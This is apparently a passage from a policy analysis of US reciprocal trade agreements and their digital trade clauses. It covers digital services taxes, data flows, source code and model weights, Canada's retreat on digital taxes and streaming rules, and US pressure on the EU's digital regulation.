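Two promises recur across the deals in nearly identical words, according to CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*. The trading partner agrees not to impose digital services taxes or similar taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact." It also agrees not to adopt measures that "discriminate against U.S. digital services" or against American products delivered online. Many deals add a promise to let data cross borders. Giardini (2025), in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, found promises about source code only in the agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia.

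The table combines the two analyses. A dash means that neither reports a clause.

| Partner | Status | Discrimination against US digital services | Digital services taxes | Data flows | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | Signed October 2025; not in force in early 2026 | Barred | Barred if discriminatory | Free transfer across trusted borders | No forced access as a condition of doing business; exception for specific investigations |
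| Malaysia | Signed October 2025; ratification undecided in July 2026 | Barred, but Malaysia keeps a right to regulate in the public interest | Barred if discriminatory | Free transfer "with appropriate protections" | As for Cambodia, with more exceptions |
| El Salvador | Signed January 2026; not in force in early 2026 | Barred | Barred if discriminatory | — | — |
| Guatemala | Signed January 2026; not in force in early 2026 | Barred | Barred if discriminatory | Free transfer | — |
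| Argentina | Signed February 2026; not in force in early 2026 | Barred | Barred if discriminatory | Free transfer | — |
| Indonesia | Signed February 2026; not in force in early 2026 | Barred | Barred if discriminatory | — | — |
| Ecuador | Signed March 2026 | Similar promise in the 2025 framework | Barred if discriminatory | — | — |
| Thailand | Framework October 2025; full agreement unsigned in mid-November 2026 | Similar promise in the framework | Barred if discriminatory | Free transfer | — |
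| Switzerland and Liechtenstein | Framework November 2025 | — | Intention not to impose them | Intentions only | — |
| South Korea | Joint fact sheet November 2025 | Promise not to discriminate against US companies | — | Transfer of location, reinsurance and personal data | — |
| European Union | Framework August 2025 | General promise on "unjustified digital trade barriers" | — | — | — |
| United Kingdom | Nonbinding deal May 2025, partly carried out | — | British tax unchanged | — | — |

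Congress did not vote on any of these deals. Manak writes in *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* that the reciprocal agreements "exclude any role for Congress" and are easy to modify or end.

The last column may be incomplete because Giardini published in December 2025, when only Cambodia and Malaysia had signed full agreements. Later partners may have accepted source code clauses too. USTR also lists signed agreements with Bangladesh, Taiwan and Jordan, which neither analysis covers.

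Many of the promises may not be binding yet. CSIS reported early in 2026 that none of the six signed agreements it studied had taken effect, because the partners had not finished their legal procedures. In July Malaysia's trade minister said the government would study the agreement and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). Thailand's prime minister signed a joint statement with Trump on 17 November, but lawyers still had to review the full text (Xinhua, *U.S., Thailand sign statement to eliminate tariffs on U.S. exports*, 2026).

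The partners also have less reason to hurry than before. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not impose tariffs under the emergency powers law he had used. Indonesia had signed its agreement the day before, accepting a tariff of up to 19 percent. After the ruling it faced a temporary tariff of 10 percent, the same as most other countries. The administration has since turned to other tariff laws. Jordan signed in July for a rate of 10 percent, while some countries may face 12.5 percent under planned tariffs related to forced labor, according to International Trade Insights' *Reciprocal Trade Agreement*.

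The two main promises, as CSIS quotes them, bind only the trading partner. A promise by Guatemala about how it treats American services does not restrict California, although Stanciuc wrote that the non-discrimination wording is broad enough to reach American state AI laws. Article 19.16, by contrast, also binds the United States. The recent deals could weaken other countries' oversight of American companies, but they don't take any decision away from American legislators.

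### What the deals contain on AI

Most of the deals' promises on digital rules concern taxes, data and online platforms. Giardini found that AI appears mainly in separate technology deals with Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which include passages on policies that favor AI innovation. Such wording is too vague to forbid a particular law. The British technology deal has been on hold since December 2025. Britain reportedly delayed an AI law to stay in line with Washington, but Giardini cites no clause requiring the delay.

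The Cambodian agreement could matter more. Cambodia promised not to require Americans to hand over a "particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. The exception for regulators and courts closely follows the one in Article 19.16, but as Giardini describes it, it applies only to source code, while the ban also covers "other proprietary knowledge."

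A developer's unpublished model weights would very likely count as proprietary knowledge. Cambodia therefore probably could not require an American developer to deposit them before selling a model, and it might not be able to use the exception to obtain them during an investigation. CCIA's request for the North American pact has the same gap. Cambodia signed a week before CCIA filed that request, so the Cambodian wording cannot have come from the filing.

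Malaysia made the same promise as Cambodia, with further exceptions for commercial contracts, critical infrastructure and government procurement. Neither country seems likely to inspect a leading AI model soon. But negotiators often reuse old text, as they did when they wrote Article 19.16. An American negotiator who wanted to protect model weights could offer Canada and Mexico the Cambodian wording.

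### How a law that names no country could discriminate

Suppose Guatemala requires any company whose chatbot has more than a million Guatemalan users to report serious incidents within three days. Suppose also that ten companies offer chatbots there, six of them American, and that the rule covers four of the American companies and one Chinese company.

The law names no country, so it does not formally discriminate. But an American official could argue that it discriminates against American companies in practice, because it covers four of the six American companies (67 percent) and only one of the four others (25 percent).

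Guatemala would reply that companies should be compared with others of similar size. All five companies above the threshold have the same duties, so the Chinese one gains no advantage over the Americans. The threshold also has a purpose unrelated to nationality. A fault in a popular chatbot reaches more people, and a small company may be unable to afford staff to handle the reports.

The law's history could weaken that reply. Suppose the first draft set the threshold at 500,000 users, and legislators doubled it after a Guatemalan developer with 900,000 users complained. The final text would be the same, but it would look like a favor to a local competitor.

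The wording of the deals could support either side. The promise on taxes includes the words "in law or in fact", but the promise on digital services, as CSIS quotes it, does not. Guatemala could argue that the negotiators left the words out on purpose, and Washington could answer that "discriminate" ordinarily covers discrimination both in law and in fact. Giardini thinks obligations based on thresholds could count as discrimination. The House Democrats' proposed USMCA footnote on unequal effects would settle the matter in Guatemala's favor if the deal contained it.

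Malaysia would have a somewhat better defense because its agreement reserves the right to regulate in the public interest. CSIS found no such reservation in the other agreements and suspects that Washington toughened its language after the Malaysian deal.

An AI law could instead set its threshold by computing power, as New York's does. If Guatemala copied New York's threshold, its law would probably cover a few Chinese developers and many more American ones. Washington would find it awkward to call that threshold anti-American when New York applies it to the same companies, although the administration opposes many state AI laws too.

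Who decides the legal argument may matter more than the argument itself. CSIS points out that the vague wording gives Washington wide latitude to define a violation, and that Washington can respond with tariffs on goods unrelated to the digital economy. A Guatemalan legislator might therefore raise the bill's threshold or drop the bill without ever learning whether the clause covered it.

### The administration's case

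The administration argues that it is defending American companies against foreign laws aimed at them. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries with "digital taxes, legislation or regulations," which he said were designed to harm American technology. The House Judiciary Committee similarly objected that a Brazilian bill on digital markets would "mainly capture American platforms."

This case is strongest for digital services taxes. A government can justify a high threshold for incident reports by the number of people at risk, but a tax on revenue already takes less from a smaller company. So if a high threshold exempts nearly every local business, it is fair to suspect that legislators wanted foreigners to pay. The complaint also predates the current administration. According to Giardini, the first Trump administration investigated eleven such taxes and threatened tariffs over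 seven. The Biden administration negotiated arrangements that delayed the taxes or credited payments against future ones.

The same complaint is harder to defend when it concerns rules on how platforms behave. The United States is pursuing competition cases in digital markets at home, so its officials evidently think that large technology companies sometimes need restraining. A foreign government could reach the same conclusion without being hostile to Americans, but that would not excuse a law that exempted an equally large local company.

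### The "containment doctrine"

CSIS thinks Washington is using the deals to keep other countries from copying the European Union's Digital Markets Act, as some have begun to do. The act requires the largest platforms to work with competing services and forbids them to favor their own products in search results and app stores. Washington has not been able to make the EU repeal it, so in CSIS's account it is getting smaller countries to promise not to adopt similar rules.

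CSIS calls this a "containment doctrine" and doubts that it will work on larger economies. It describes the digital markets of the six countries with signed agreements as negligible compared with those of Brazil, South Korea or the EU. Brazil kept its bill even after USTR opened an investigation that covered digital trade. South Korea tried to avoid confrontation by drafting a narrower bill about how platforms treat the merchants who use them, but Washington objected to that too.

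The administration does not appear to have answered CSIS directly. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, defended his country's agreement in terms that would also answer CSIS. He told parliament that the tax clause rules out only discriminatory taxes and that the agreement was non-binding, according to Newswav's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty*. He was right that Malaysia can still tax American companies on the same terms as others. But CSIS describes the clauses in the signed agreements as binding, so his assurance that the agreement is non-binding holds only until it takes effect.

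Another objection is that the deals vary too much to reflect a doctrine. Britain kept its digital services tax. Switzerland and Liechtenstein only stated what they intended to do. The KPMG tax advisers Pepper, Plowgian and Turley (2025) noted that Vietnam's framework of October 2025 did not include the tax promise that Thailand accepted the same day. Giardini concludes that a government does not have to accept every digital clause to get a deal. American negotiators seem to have pursued a list of complaints wherever they could rather than a single plan, although the effect on a small country may be the same.

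In *The Rules Washington Is Writing*, the trade lawyer Appleton is more alarmed than CSIS. He calls the deals "governance agreements" that lock in the future policies of America's trading partners. Some clauses support him, such as those requiring Cambodia and Malaysia to consult Washington before making digital trade agreements with other countries if those agreements would jeopardize essential American interests.

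Governments may also be retreating from digital rules without signing trade deals. Giardini compared the eight months before Trump ordered officials to scrutinize foreign digital rules in early 2025 with the eight months after. In the second period, the Digital Policy Alert database recorded less than half as many developments in direct digital taxes and about a quarter fewer restrictions on data flows. Total entries fell only 4 percent, from 2,428 to 2,328, so a general slowdown does not explain these declines.

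Giardini does not claim that American pressure caused the drop. Some governments were already changing their policies. India, for example, dropped a levy on electronic commerce in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and removed a related levy on digital advertising in April 2025.

### Canada's tax and streaming rules

Canada's retreat is easier to trace to American pressure. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 percent digital services tax. He called the tax a "blatant attack" and said he would set a new tariff on Canadian goods within a week, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump cuts off US trade talks with Canada* (2025). Within days Canada announced it would withdraw the tax, and it repealed the law in March 2026.

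The payments that Canada demanded from streaming services lasted a little longer. In the spring of 2026 the broadcasting regulator tripled them to 15 percent of a service's Canadian revenue, according to a news report that Plawiuk (2026) reposted. In June the government announced it would undo the decision. The law professor Geist (2026) reports in *Digital Trade Alignment* that a court filing in July confirmed the whole scheme had ended, including the original 5 percent.

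Canada got little in return for its concessions. Greer said it deserved no real credit for "doing something bad and then undoing it," according to Wealth Professional's *Canada–US trade negotiations stall as Ottawa's concessions go unrecognized*. On 20 July Trump signed proclamations for 50 percent tariffs on some Canadian goods, citing "discriminatory treatment of American products." The proclamations relied on a section of the Tariff Act of 1930 that no president had used before to impose duties, according to *Reading the Trade War* (Appleton, 2026).

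On 18 August, hours before those tariffs were due to start, Trump announced a deal and a three-day pause. USTR's announcement listed "digital trade alignment" among the contents, while the Canadian government named no terms. Geist expected the phrase to cover the two policies Canada had already dropped, and probably the Online News Act as well. He also thought it could limit Canada's plans for a sovereign cloud. A trade commitment would have made these changes hard for a later Canadian government to reverse.

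The Logic, a Canadian business publication, quoted a critic who objected in terms close to Warren's. She wrote that Canada would be "giving up on the future" if it traded its ability to govern the digital economy for lower tariffs on aluminum and cars.

The deal collapsed on 21 August, and the two governments disagree about why. Besides the dispute over language and culture, Carney objected to late American terms that restricted Canada's trade arrangements with other countries. American officials mostly blamed late Canadian demands, especially over tariffs on heavy trucks, according to Xinhua's *Why the latest round of Canada-U.S. trade talks collapsed?* (2026). Wingrove's *Canada demand for trucks tariff relief imperiled trade talks* (2026) also reported the truck dispute. DW's *Tariffs spat* (2026) emphasized Carney's refusal to match American tariffs on China.

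These accounts are compatible, since each side may have added demands at the end. Geist (2026) writes in *Culture Off the Table?* that digital alignment was apparently not a major source of contention, although Canada rejected a change to its discoverability rules. He thinks the government was willing to give up payments from foreign companies but not its power over how Canadians find their own culture.

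*Culture change* (Collins, 2026) reports that after the deal collapsed, the Bloc Québécois leader, Yves-François Blanchet, called on Carney to restore the tax and the streaming payments. Because the deal failed, it would not stop Parliament from restoring them.

None of these disputes was about access to source code or model weights. On AI, Geist wanted Ottawa to seek a promise that Canadian companies and agencies could use the most capable American models on the same security terms as their American counterparts.

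### Pressure on the European Union

The United States has pushed the EU harder but gained less. In March 2025, USTR listed the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, as trade barriers. In the August 2025 framework, the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not to adopt network usage fees, which would make services with heavy traffic pay internet providers. But the European Commission said the two acts were not part of the negotiations.

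The United States kept pressing Europe over its digital rules. The commerce secretary linked a better deal on steel and aluminum to a rollback of those rules. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans: Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four leaders of nongovernmental organizations that work on disinformation and online hate.

The EU reportedly delayed several fines against American companies during the trade dispute, but it did impose them, fining Google €2.95 billion, Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. As of early 2026, CSIS saw no sign that Brussels was retreating from either act. The EU also gave up little with its promise on network fees, which it had repeatedly considered but never adopted.

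In May 2026, the EU decided to delay its AI Act after more than a year of American complaints about European regulation. The timing alone does not show that the complaints caused the delay, and the trade framework's known digital terms include no promise about AI.

### Industry requests and American demands

The American demands often match what technology companies wanted, as they did on Canada's streaming and news laws. Malaysia agreed to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay a contribution. Giardini reported that this promise was missing from the agreement's text, but Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity* places it in an annex.

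Some overlap between what companies request and what the deals contain is expected, because USTR asks companies every year which foreign rules hurt them. A match shows that the companies and the government wanted the same thing, but not that officials would have ignored the issue without the lobbying. Officials probably would have opposed digital services taxes anyway, since the United States was fighting them years before the donations that Warren and Schakowsky asked about.

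The companies also did not get everything they wanted. Britain kept its tax, and Europe kept the acts the companies most dislike. Negotiators may have given up those points to win others, so these failures do not prove that lobbying had little influence.

The evidence linking American threats to foreign concessions is much stronger than the evidence linking those threats to particular companies. Trump named Canada's tax as his reason for ending the talks, and Canada withdrew the tax within days. Tracing his demand to a particular company would require similar evidence, such as a record of what executives asked for in private and what officials promised them.
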